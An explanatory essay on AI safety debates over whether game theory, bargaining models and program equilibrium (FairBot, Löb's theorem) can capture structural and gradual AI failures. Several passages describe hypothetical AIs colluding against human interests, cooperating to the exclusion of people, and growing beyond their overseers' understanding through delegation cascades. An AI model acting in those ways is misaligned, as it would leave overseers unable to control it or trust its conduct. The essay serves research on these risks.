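# Bargaining Superintelligences and Structural Risk: Can Game Theory Describe Gradual AI Failures?

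## The dispute and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its early theory concerned superintelligence, a machine that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Theorists often described such a machine as a maximizer, an agent that always chooses according to one fixed ranking of outcomes, called its utility function. A world could contain one such agent or several. People in the field call a world multipolar when several powerful actors coexist and none dominates.

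Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the natural tool for thinking about several powerful actors. Researchers disagree about whether it can also describe failures in which people gradually lose control of AI systems, with no decisive moment and no culprit. The disagreement grew out of an argument over what AI safety researchers had been studying.

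### Charge, defence and reply

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made the charge at length in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021). He wrote that the rationality and effective altruism communities, two overlapping circles in which much early safety work took place, had become biased towards ignoring situations in which many AI systems serve many people. As part of his explanation, he says that influential thinkers in the rationality community deliberately avoided the subject for a time because they feared that discussing whose values a powerful AI would serve might set companies and states against each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that produced much of the early theory, then built its 2015 research agenda around aligning one agent with one principal, the person it serves. Critch thinks this was a sensible place to start, but suspects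 that MIRI's friends defended it for too long. He also lists exceptions to this bias, including *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on how whole societies get stuck in bad arrangements.

Others have since made the same criticism. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the vast majority of AI safety research has studied a single AI system, often together with a single human. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this focus to an assumption that artificial general intelligence will arrive as one monolithic system, and argues that it might first appear in groups of weaker agents with complementary skills. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, extends the criticism to AI research in general, arguing that it builds agents that treat the world as a stationary,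 external source of feedback.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of how AI safety and AI ethics researchers engage with each other's concerns, found only six papers in which the two fields engage over the idea that individually safe systems may be unsafe together. Roughly 14 to 16 percent of the papers discussed races between developers. Because the review covers contact between the two fields, it is a poor guide to what safety researchers discuss among themselves, but it suggests that interactions among AI systems get less attention than competition among developers.

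In the first long comment on *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the communities Critch was criticising. His rough guess was that fewer than 2 percent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, dealt with several AIs, compared with 10 to 20 percent of those communities' work. He had in mind topics such as game theory among AIs, protocols for reaching agreements, and designs that make bargaining less likely to break down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing AI from causing suffering on a cosmic scale, has an even stronger claim to have studied situations with several AIs. It focuses on bargaining failure, an outcome worse for every party than an agreement they could have reached. Torges (2021) argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that such a failure between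 AI systems could be an existential catastrophe, and that successfully aligning each system would not be enough to prevent it.

Critch accepted Christiano's comparison but said it missed his point. He was comparing the alignment community with the people who are best at shifting power in the world, and he found it weak by that standard. Christiano then distinguished studying how conflict damages things that everybody wants from trying to change who holds power. He said the community does a great deal of the first and avoids the second. By this stage neither man was arguing about the subject of the reply, which is what the models of several AIs contained.

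The reply is roughly that even if safety researchers did study several AIs, they studied a handful of coherent agents with fixed goals that threaten and bargain with one another, and several maximizers are still not a structure. No single text seems to make this argument in full; its parts come from several authors. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch describes processes that tend to the same result whichever agents carry out the steps, so aligning or shutting down one particular AI or company would not be enough to stop them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already asked analysts to look at the incentives and surroundings that actors share, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, Jan Kulveit's research group observed that almost all of game theory describes agents at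 one level, such as two companies, while the group was interested in "vertical" relations, such as the one between a company and its employees. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit still knew of no good mathematical formalism for agents made up of other agents.

This description of the earlier work is mostly fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, deals largely with "powerful agent-like systems", though it allows that the same failures may occur among humans who use narrow AI tools. A later agenda from the Center concerns powerful AIs that make credible commitments to each other, for instance through programs that can read one another's code. The word "multipolar" covers a range of situations, which obscures some of the difference between the two sides. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats it as a spectrum,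 with a few national AI projects somewhere in the middle and a diverse network of AI agents, people and hybrids at the far end. Bargaining theory best fits the case of a few national projects.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch raised a worry that the defence does not address. Research that helps machines cooperate could also help them cooperate to the exclusion of people, who would then be gradually displaced. If he is right, AIs could avoid every bargaining failure and the slow failure would still happen.

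Readers of *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* also disagreed about how well game theory describes power. One wrote that power is partly recursive, in that A has power because B does things for A, and B does them partly because A has power, while everyone else watches and adjusts. That reader thought game-theoretic equilibria were a long way from capturing most such dynamics. Another disagreed and cited the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. Judging between these views requires knowing what an equilibrium is.

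### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two firms each run an AI system that approves loans. Each must decide whether to keep paying human reviewers to check the system's decisions. The firms are the players. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do, and each firm has two strategies, keeping the reviewers or dropping them. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. The table gives Firm A's payoff first.

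| | Firm B keeps reviewers | Firm B drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps reviewers** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A drops reviewers** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping them. If B drops its reviewers, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping them. So A does better by dropping its reviewers, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms drop their reviewers and get 1 each.

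That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A firm that brought its reviewers back while the other did not would fall from 1 to 0. This is the game's only equilibrium, and it is not Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off, and here both firms would be better off with 3 each. The other three outcomes are all efficient, including the two in which one firm gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so an efficient outcome need not be fair. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which all players do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect.

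The game already explains how a bad outcome can happen without a bad actor. If new managers took over both firms and the numbers in the table stayed the same, the firms would still cut their reviewers. But whoever writes the table has to fix the players, their options and their preferences before play begins, and play lasts a single move. Much of the reply is an objection to those fixed inputs.

### Structural risk

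Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, criticised the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a system misbehaves or a person misuses it. They wanted analysts to also consider how a technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. One of their examples is the European railway system before 1914. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so contributed to the First World War, even though the railways worked as intended.

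They apply a counterfactual test by asking whether the risk would fall if one actor behaved differently, for example if a malicious user gave up or an engineer took more care. They argue that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

On this test, structural risk is a matter of degree, which in the loan game depends on the number of firms. A single firm that keeps its reviewers preserves half of the oversight if there are two firms, but only a hundredth if there are a hundred. In the larger market, it may also go out of business before it can preserve even that much.

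AI and structure influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and missiles, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI. They leave open how plausible this scenario is.

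Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a real case to illustrate how structure affects AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

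It is debatable how structural this case was. The post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) attributes it partly to incompetence as well as to bad incentives, and one reader objected to calling it an accident because the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety. The result of the one-actor test depends on who counts as the actor. A careful engineer might have changed little if colleagues under the same pressure would have switched the brake off anyway. A chief executive who made clear that safety came first would probably have changed a lot, at least at that company.

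The same post argues that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger is structural. People still estimate it. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural and likens it to climate change. Critch attributes the largest share of his own estimate to problems other than misaligned individual systems, and adopts Dafoe's term for them. Krueger and Critch may differ in what they count as structural as well as in how much danger they see. A reader of Krueger's post also pointed out a drawback of the word "structural", which can suggest that no particular person or organisation did wrong.

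### Oversight, delegation and drift

Three dynamics seem to fall outside a model of bargaining maximizers. The first, competitive erosion of oversight, is the gradual loss of human checks on AI because actors who keep them fall behind. The loan firms are a simplified example. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, described how this might happen with autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him as saying that the United States would go down that path only if its adversaries did and it found itself "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed". Work knew the accident risks well, but on his account the other side's speed would create pressure to accept them.

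In a delegation cascade, a person gives authority to an AI, which passes it on to further AIs, until no one who gave it can follow how it is used. Critch describes such a chain in one version of the "Production Web", a fictional economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Engineers hand their projects to coding software. Some companies use the coding software to produce negotiation software, and one builds manager software that decides what to make next and instructs the coding software. Eventually, the companies' board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, similarly feared that people in the real world will lose track of millions of autonomous agents.

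Institutional drift is a change in what an institution does because its surroundings change while its formal rules stay the same. The Production Web is also an example of this. Its legal system still judges companies by the consumer welfare standard, an antitrust rule under which the main question is whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, for example through high prices. The automated companies sell plentiful goods very cheaply, so it is hard to bring a case against them. Nobody has repealed or broken the rule, but it no longer catches the harm that matters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI developers, which can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, though it attributes this more to the organisations' own dynamics than to changed surroundings. Critch's two cases are fictional, so they show what the terms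 mean but are not evidence that anything of the kind has happened.

### Several agents, slow change and structure

All three dynamics are slow, and it is tempting to treat "structural" as another word for "gradual". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, builds slowness into the definition: structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that stretch over long enough for people to have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. (The document then leaves such risks out of its scope, because a single technical solution is unlikely.)

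Critch's "flash war" does not fit that definition. Two countries deter each other with AI systems that watch for an attack and automatically retaliate with all-out annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In a second version, humans receive the detector's warnings and are under public instructions to retaliate, and a false alarm has the same result. One can call this an accident because better detectors would help, but the practice of meeting threats with threats is also a cause, and even if one country perfected its detector, the other's could still fail. Critch suggests that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call this a structural risk, even though it happens suddenly.

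A slow duel is the opposite case. An AI-run conglomerate might set out to ruin a rival and spend thirty years buying up its suppliers and luring away its customers. This involves two agents and gradual change, but the danger would disappear if the aggressor gave up its plan. By contrast, the slow war that Critch describes, in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots until no one is left, is structural as well as slow, because each side builds in response to the other.

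Critch asked his readers not to dwell on speed. He suggested that researchers might start with fast stories, which are easier to specify in technical terms because they involve the highest proportion of automated decisions, and then see what changes when slower humans carry out some of the steps. It is far from obvious how much would carry over. The players, weapons and orders stay fixed throughout a flash war, but they have time to change in gradual disempowerment, later writers' name for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps.

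## What the early documents modelled

The reply is a claim about texts, so anyone can check it by reading them. Five questions are useful for each text: how many players there are, whether each pursues one coherent set of goals, whether they can read each other's code, how long the story runs, and what part humans and institutions play. The answers vary a good deal, even among documents from the same organisation.

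### Two programs and a single move

The best evidence for the reply is a MIRI paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014). (Christiano later defended the field against Critch.) It studied two programs that receive each other's source code and then play the game once. The researchers wanted programs that could cooperate without being exact copies of each other, and that would never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Their programs decide by searching for proofs about what the opponent will do. The model includes no humans or institutions, and nothing happens after the single move. The researchers concede that such programs are often very far from efficient.

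MIRI's programs each follow a rule about proofs and do not maximise anything, so it is not quite accurate to describe them as a group of maximisers. MIRI's researchers use payoffs to compare one rule with another. For example, they count it as a fault if a program cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated regardless, since defecting would have earned it a higher payoff. They also tried to define what would make one program the best of its kind, but several natural definitions failed. The coherent agent that critics have in mind is whoever chooses which program to submit.

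The paper analysed only pairs of programs, though it also discussed larger populations. It warned that an ecology of an older type of program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would be "akin to an all-out war between incompatible cliques". It also cited earlier work on many-player dilemmas in which cooperation survives attempts by groups to defect together.

The paper addressed whether rational agents can ever justify cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which philosophers had argued over since the 1960s, and it took inspiration from rival theories of rational choice. It was not a forecast of how AIs would share the world. It therefore only weakly supports the defence that MIRI studied multipolar futures, and it is equally weak evidence that MIRI expected such futures to consist of two transparent programs.

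Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, also involve two players. An agent that expects threats adopts an extra goal that it does not really care about, so that threats will target that goal instead of its real ones. In the version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, a threatener and a target each choose once. The idea works only if the threatener believes the agent has the new goal, and Jesse Clifton, who wrote the agenda, doubts that this would be easy. He thinks, as critics later argued, that advanced AI systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals, and that they would have to signal them through their actions. He also asks how anyone would train a machine-learning system to choose a suitable surrogate.

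### Governments, factions and uploads

Several other early documents are mainly about people. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a race between states to build an AI capable of designing its own successors. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a disaster would threaten everybody while the benefits of coming first would go to the winner, so each state would have a reason to accept more risk than was good for the world as a whole. For example, with more computing power, AIs could run much faster than people or in very large numbers, which would speed up progress but make it infeasible for humans to supervise them in detail. States might adopt obviously risky systems to gain an advantage, and the most optimistic or careless states would tend to take the lead.

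That description outlines competitive erosion of oversight, and one of its authors was at MIRI three years before the paper on cooperation by proof. It is only a few sentences long, though, and the erosion leads to a sudden event, either an accident or one state gaining a large enough lead to disarm its rivals. Shulman and Armstrong also sketched a model in which the risk depends on the number of competitors, chance variation in development times, how much faster a competitor can go by accepting a given risk, and how strongly the competitors prefer safe AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) then modelled several teams racing to build the first AI.

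Suffering-risk researchers also wrote about races. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik expected governments to take over the development of advanced AI eventually, and feared that hostility between them would lead them to skimp on safety. He thought a race among a dozen private developers could be even worse, because they might be unable to coordinate. His remedies were treaties, better verification, stronger international bodies and, in the long run, some form of global governance. He was not very hopeful about them, and quoted Ted Greenwood's conclusion from the 1980s that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from making a technological change it wanted and was then able to make.

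Institutions therefore feature prominently in this essay, but only as things that governments either build or fail to build. Tomasik does not consider institutional drift, in which a treaty body would survive with its rules intact while the technology it inspects turned into something else.

Tomasik's other 2013 essay, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, is about bargaining between people with different values. In its example, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them, race to control the first general AI. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. Victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so each side's expected payoff is 50. If they agree to remove the animals that the ecologists care about least and keep the rest, each might get a guaranteed 60. Tomasik accepted that such bargains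 favour the strong, since the terms depend on each side's chance of winning a fight.

This essay has the longest timescale of any of these documents. Tomasik calculated that a congress for our supercluster of galaxies, meeting every 110 million years, could meet about 10,000 times in a trillion years. He doubted that a bargain could last, because AIs would have to keep the same goals for billions of years while they learned and changed. He thought this would be very hard to achieve in such complex systems, and expected the values of AIs in distant galaxies to diverge. A suffering-risk researcher had therefore raised the problem of changing goals by 2013, though he gave it only a paragraph and didn't model it.

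The oldest document in the group, Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), fits the reply worst. It explores how the world might end "not with a bang but a whimper". In its main scenario, some people upload themselves, meaning that they copy their minds into software, and then make many more copies. Engineers learn to separate out parts of a mind, such as its ability to do arithmetic, and connect them with parts of other minds. Uploads begin to buy in arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. More efficient competitors gradually displace those who prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious.

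Nobody in this scenario has to threaten anyone or intend the outcome. Bostrom also explained why people might fail to prevent it even if they foresaw it. A million people may all want minds like theirs to survive, but each person's contribution would make a negligible difference, so they spend their money on other things. A single country could not solve the problem by protecting its less productive minds, because it would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would start again among countries. Leaders who foresaw this might give up the protection before anyone overtook them.

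Bostrom distinguished two ways of losing such a competition. The minds we value might die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking. The second is close to what later writers call gradual disempowerment. His uploads also come close to a delegation cascade, since they hand over one function after another until nothing of the original mind may be left to benefit. A mind can also break up into modules, and modules can combine into something much larger than a mind. These changes are hard to model in a game whose players must be listed before it starts.

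Bostrom's uploads compete with each other, however, so the scenario has no human overseers whose checks could gradually weaken. He suggested that powerful newcomers might influence governments to pass laws in their favour, but that would be a change of law rather than institutional drift. He also said he did not know whether any of this was the likely course of events. Because he worked at Oxford, outside MIRI and the suffering-risk groups, his paper is better evidence of the ideas available to the field than of how those groups used them.

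Bostrom's remedy may help to explain why the field looked so fixed on a single agent. He argued that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control such competition, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind we value. A singleton might be a world government, a stable alliance, a shared moral code or a superintelligent machine. Some of those who later concentrated on a single superintelligence may have thought about multipolar worlds first and concluded that such worlds could not stay safe.

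The table compares these documents with the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda.

| Document | Players | Coherence | Can they read each other's code? | Time | Humans and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A growing population of uploads | Minds split up and recombine | No, but some might verify lasting commitments by mind-scanning | Open-ended | Laws, taxes and a global authority could decide who thrives |
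| Shulman and Armstrong | Rival states | Each state acts as one | No, and treaties are hard to verify | Leads of months or years | States run the race and supervise less as it speeds up |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, arms-race essay | Governments and private developers | Each acts as one | No | The years before advanced AI | Treaties and global bodies are the remedy |
| Tomasik | Factions with different values | Fixed goals, with doubts | No | Up to a trillion years | People make the bargains, and stable institutions help to keep them |
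| Barasz and colleagues | Two programs | Each follows one fixed rule | Yes | One move | None |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020 agenda | Two in most of the formal models | Mostly agent-like, with caveats | In some models | Mostly short games, some lasting dilemmas | Overseers, AI delegates, states and treaties |

Readable code is central to only one of the six documents and important in one other, although the reply treats it as typical of this work.

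### A close reading of the 2020 agenda

The agenda is the fairest test of the reply because it sets out what a suffering-risk group planned to study. Clifton writes about "cooperation failures", in which he includes destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over extended periods. Such dilemmas could easily include a slow decline in oversight.

Clifton defines a social dilemma formally. Suppose each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than P, R is greater than S, 2R is greater than T + S, and at least one of greed and fear is positive. Greed, T − R, is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear, P − S, is what a player avoids losing by defecting against a defector. In the loan game from the previous section, R is 3, P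 is 1, T is 5 and S is 0. Greed is 2 and fear is 1, so each firm has both incentives to drop its reviewers.

One motive can be present without the other. In the Stag Hunt, another of Clifton's examples, R is 3, P is 1, T is 2 and S is 0. Fear is still 1, but greed is −1. A firm with these payoffs would keep its reviewers if it trusted its rival to do the same, so a credible promise might be enough to save them. If greed is positive as well, a promise achieves little unless something enforces it. Anyone who wants to stop oversight from eroding would need to know which of these games the firms are playing.

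The agenda contains at least some of what a theory of gradual failure would need. Clifton mentions that other researchers have used social dilemmas to study pollution and the overuse of shared resources, which can involve very many people and build up over decades. But he defines social dilemmas for two players and does not develop those cases. He also notes that most research on programs that read each other's code has dealt with two players and a single round, and that the learning methods he discusses for promoting cooperation assume two players with no private information.

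The agenda gives far more space to credibility and bargaining. Clifton devotes one section to whether agents can make others believe their promises and threats, and another to ways of settling disputes peacefully. Similar questions come up in the sections on strategy, machine learning and human overseers. At one point he imagines AIs that become steadily harder for their overseers to understand, which is the sort of slow change the critics worry about. He treats this loss of oversight as background to the question of whether such AIs would want to make commitments early, while people could still see enough of their workings to believe them.

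Clifton treats delegation in much the same way. The section on AI delegates discusses a scheme in which a person answers a question by consulting other people, who consult others in turn. One could ask at what point the person at the top of this long chain stops understanding what the others are doing, but Clifton is mainly concerned with threats that delegates or their users might make against one another. He suggests that a manual for the people in the chain could include advice on bargaining.

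He allowed for AIs that are not maximizers, and the critics are wrong if they think otherwise. Besides allowing for people who use narrow tools, he warned that systems with humans in the loop, or AIs produced by evolution-like training, might follow a tangle of rules of thumb that no utility function captures easily. For such cases he turned to behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play. In experiments, for instance, people often reject an unfair share of a sum of money even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

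Clifton also warned that naive use of idealised models of rationality might do more harm than good, and cited an argument that this had happened in Cold War strategy. He thought it plausible that the formal tools would be of limited use for understanding the AI systems that people eventually build. These warnings already made much of the reply, so it was not new, but they only pointed out what the models might miss and did not model structural failure themselves.

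The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrated on threats and war. In its introduction to the agenda, it explained that threats by powerful AIs, or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of the suffering it wanted to prevent. Elsewhere it singled out cases in which agents deliberately cause great suffering, a category that excludes slow failures in which nobody intends the harm. The Center could leave those failures out without believing that they were unlikely or that game theory could not describe them.

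### The scope widens

Two other agendas appeared in 2020. Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) classifies situations by whether one or several human parties delegate to one or several AI systems. Critch thought researchers had neglected the case with several of both. ARCHES includes among its dangerous social conditions unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, and enfeeblement, in which people lose skills because machines do the tasks that required them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, counts understanding, communication, commitment and institutions among the things that make cooperation possible. It treats institutions mostly as aids to cooperation, so it covers how to build them more than how they decay.

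Torges moved the Center's work towards human organisations. He modelled two AI developers who want their systems to be compatible, so that the systems do not later fail to reach agreement, though each developer may prefer a different way of achieving this. If one is clearly ahead, the other can adapt. If they are closely matched, they may settle on different designs and discover the incompatibility too late. To compare the options, Torges used transaction cost economics, which does not assume that everyone is well informed or that agreements enforce themselves. He tentatively concluded that agreeing on compatible features would involve lower transaction costs than merging the projects.

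One of Torges's suggestions requires hardly any foresight. In his example, two laboratories release early systems that interact badly, and neither knows why. Both tinker with later versions until the trouble stops, and good habits emerge that nobody planned. The same process could also produce bad habits, though Torges does not explore this. In a footnote, he adds that bargaining failure is not the only risk in a world with several AIs, and points readers to ARCHES and to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work on structural risk. So by 2021, at least one author at the Center knew about the other research and regarded his own as part of a larger subject.

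*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers much more of that subject. It distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goals fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high. A theory that treats every failure as a lack of cooperation leaves out collusion. Including it addresses part of Critch's worry that AIs might get along very well with each other at humanity's expense.

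The report then lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Two come directly from bargaining theory. Information asymmetries arise when agents know different things, and commitment problems arise when agents can't make promises that others believe. A third, multi-agent security, concerns attacks that become possible when many systems are connected.

The remaining four are closer to what the critics had asked for. Network effects arise when a small change in some agents, or in the links between them, alters the behaviour of the whole network. Selection pressures favour some behaviours over others as developers train AIs and users choose among them, so a harmful trait can spread without anyone wanting it. Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adapting to one another and set off feedback loops. Emergent agency occurs when a group develops new goals or abilities that its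 members do not have individually. By 2025 the two camps were writing together, and Jesse Clifton and Jan Kulveit both co-wrote the report. Kulveit's complaint about the lack of a formalism for agents made of other agents is part of the reply.

The report's seven factors are a list of causes, which is easier to extend than a model. Competitive erosion of oversight would fit best under selection pressures, although the report focuses more on how selection shapes AI agents than on how it shapes the companies that are supposed to check them. A delegation cascade would involve network effects and perhaps emergent agency. Institutional drift has no entry of its own. The report does not combine the seven factors in a single mathematical framework, and doing so may be impossible.

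The field as a whole has broadened, but the Center, one of its oldest groups, has specialised. Its 2026 agenda, on powerful AIs that make credible commitments, is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. That is much closer to the reply's description than the 2020 agenda was. A critic who read only the Center's newest document would therefore misunderstand the rest of the field.

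These texts suggest that the reply is right about emphasis. The formal work from MIRI and the Center mostly concerns two players with stable aims, and none of the documents up to 2020 models an institution whose function changes while its rules stay the same. But the reply overstates its point when it says that this work *only* added more maximizers. The documents also discuss races that reduce supervision, goals that change over time and humans who bargain badly, and Bostrom had published a detailed story of gradual loss before most of the other work existed.

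This comparison covers documents that are prominent because the two sides keep citing them, and a different selection might look narrower or broader. A tally of topics is also a poor measure of where researchers put their effort, because it counts a sentence about supervision in an extended abstract the same as a theorem that took months to prove. Christiano's estimate of how many papers deal with several AIs has the same weakness, since it classifies papers by subject and ignores their assumptions.

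What people chose to model with a theory is a poor guide to what the theory can model. Economists have used the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same four payoffs, for both pollution and arms races. MIRI's proofs would show whether its results hold only for two programs that can read each other perfectly. If so, the critics have found a real limit. If the results also hold with more players and less transparency, the narrow focus was a choice.

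## Bargaining theory for agents that can read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move for that player. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by replacing only its own. The term comes from *Program Equilibrium* (2004) by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. He had in mind software that acts for people on the internet, such as the simple agents that bid on eBay. He built on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

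### Programs that recognise their copies

Suppose each of the two loan firms lets a program decide whether to keep its reviewers (cooperate) or drop them (defect). Both firms submit a program that Tennenholtz described, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both firms keep their reviewers and get 3 each.

If Firm A submits anything else, Firm B's program detects that the texts differ and drops B's reviewers. A can then do no better than drop its own reviewers and get 1, so it has no reason to switch, and neither does B. The game still lasts a single move, and nobody enforces a contract. Defecting is attractive in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma because A can change its move without changing B's, but here a change to A's program also changes B's move.

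Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem for any number of players. Suppose the players could reach an outcome by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random. Programs that compare texts can sustain that outcome in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the loan game, a firm can always secure 1, so the theorem allows a lopsided arrangement in which B always keeps its reviewers while A drops its own half the time, for average payoffs of 4 to A and 1.5 to B. B accepts this because A's program would respond to any change in B's program by always dropping A's reviewers, leaving B with at most 1.

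The theorem applies to a hundred firms as well as to two, so the early work used few players partly by choice. The theorem's weakness is that it allows very many equilibria and gives no reason to expect one over another.

Matching texts is also a very fragile test. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AIs, points out in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one programmer might type an extra space or write the same rule in different words, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Either change would make both programs defect. In a market of a hundred firms, a stray space in one firm's file could lead the other ninety-nine to drop their reviewers.

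### Cooperation without identical code

Barasz and colleagues designed programs that search for proofs about their opponents instead of comparing texts. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as its formal system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will too.

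When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. This is surprising because each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, which would make both searches fail and both programs defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, *then* the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove the statement itself.

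In this case the statement is "both programs cooperate". It follows from the code that if there is a proof that the first program cooperates, the second will cooperate, and vice versa. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will. This is the conditional that Löb's theorem requires, so a proof that both cooperate exists, and each program finds it and cooperates.

FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs, whether they are written in different programming languages or, in some cases, use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which adds a check that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

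The main proofs assumed that programs could search for proofs without limit. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can only consider proofs up to a certain number of characters. Two FairBots defect if their limits are too low for them to find a proof, but they cooperate when both limits are above some length, even if the limits differ. Critch reported that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked about this case got it wrong at first.

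Limited searches could still be useless in practice. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program and see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this by cooperating with some small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

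When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but every level has a 5 percent chance of cooperating without simulating further. The chain ends after about twenty levels on average, and each level above copies the cooperation below it. With the loan game's payoffs, an opponent that always defects earns 5 in one case out of twenty and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. This method needs no proofs, only an accurate way to run the other program. Researchers have begun to test language models in open-source games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

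### Why rational parties fight

It is fairly obvious what the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma should agree on, but in most disputes the parties want different agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk worried mainly about these disputes. Much of the theory comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it.

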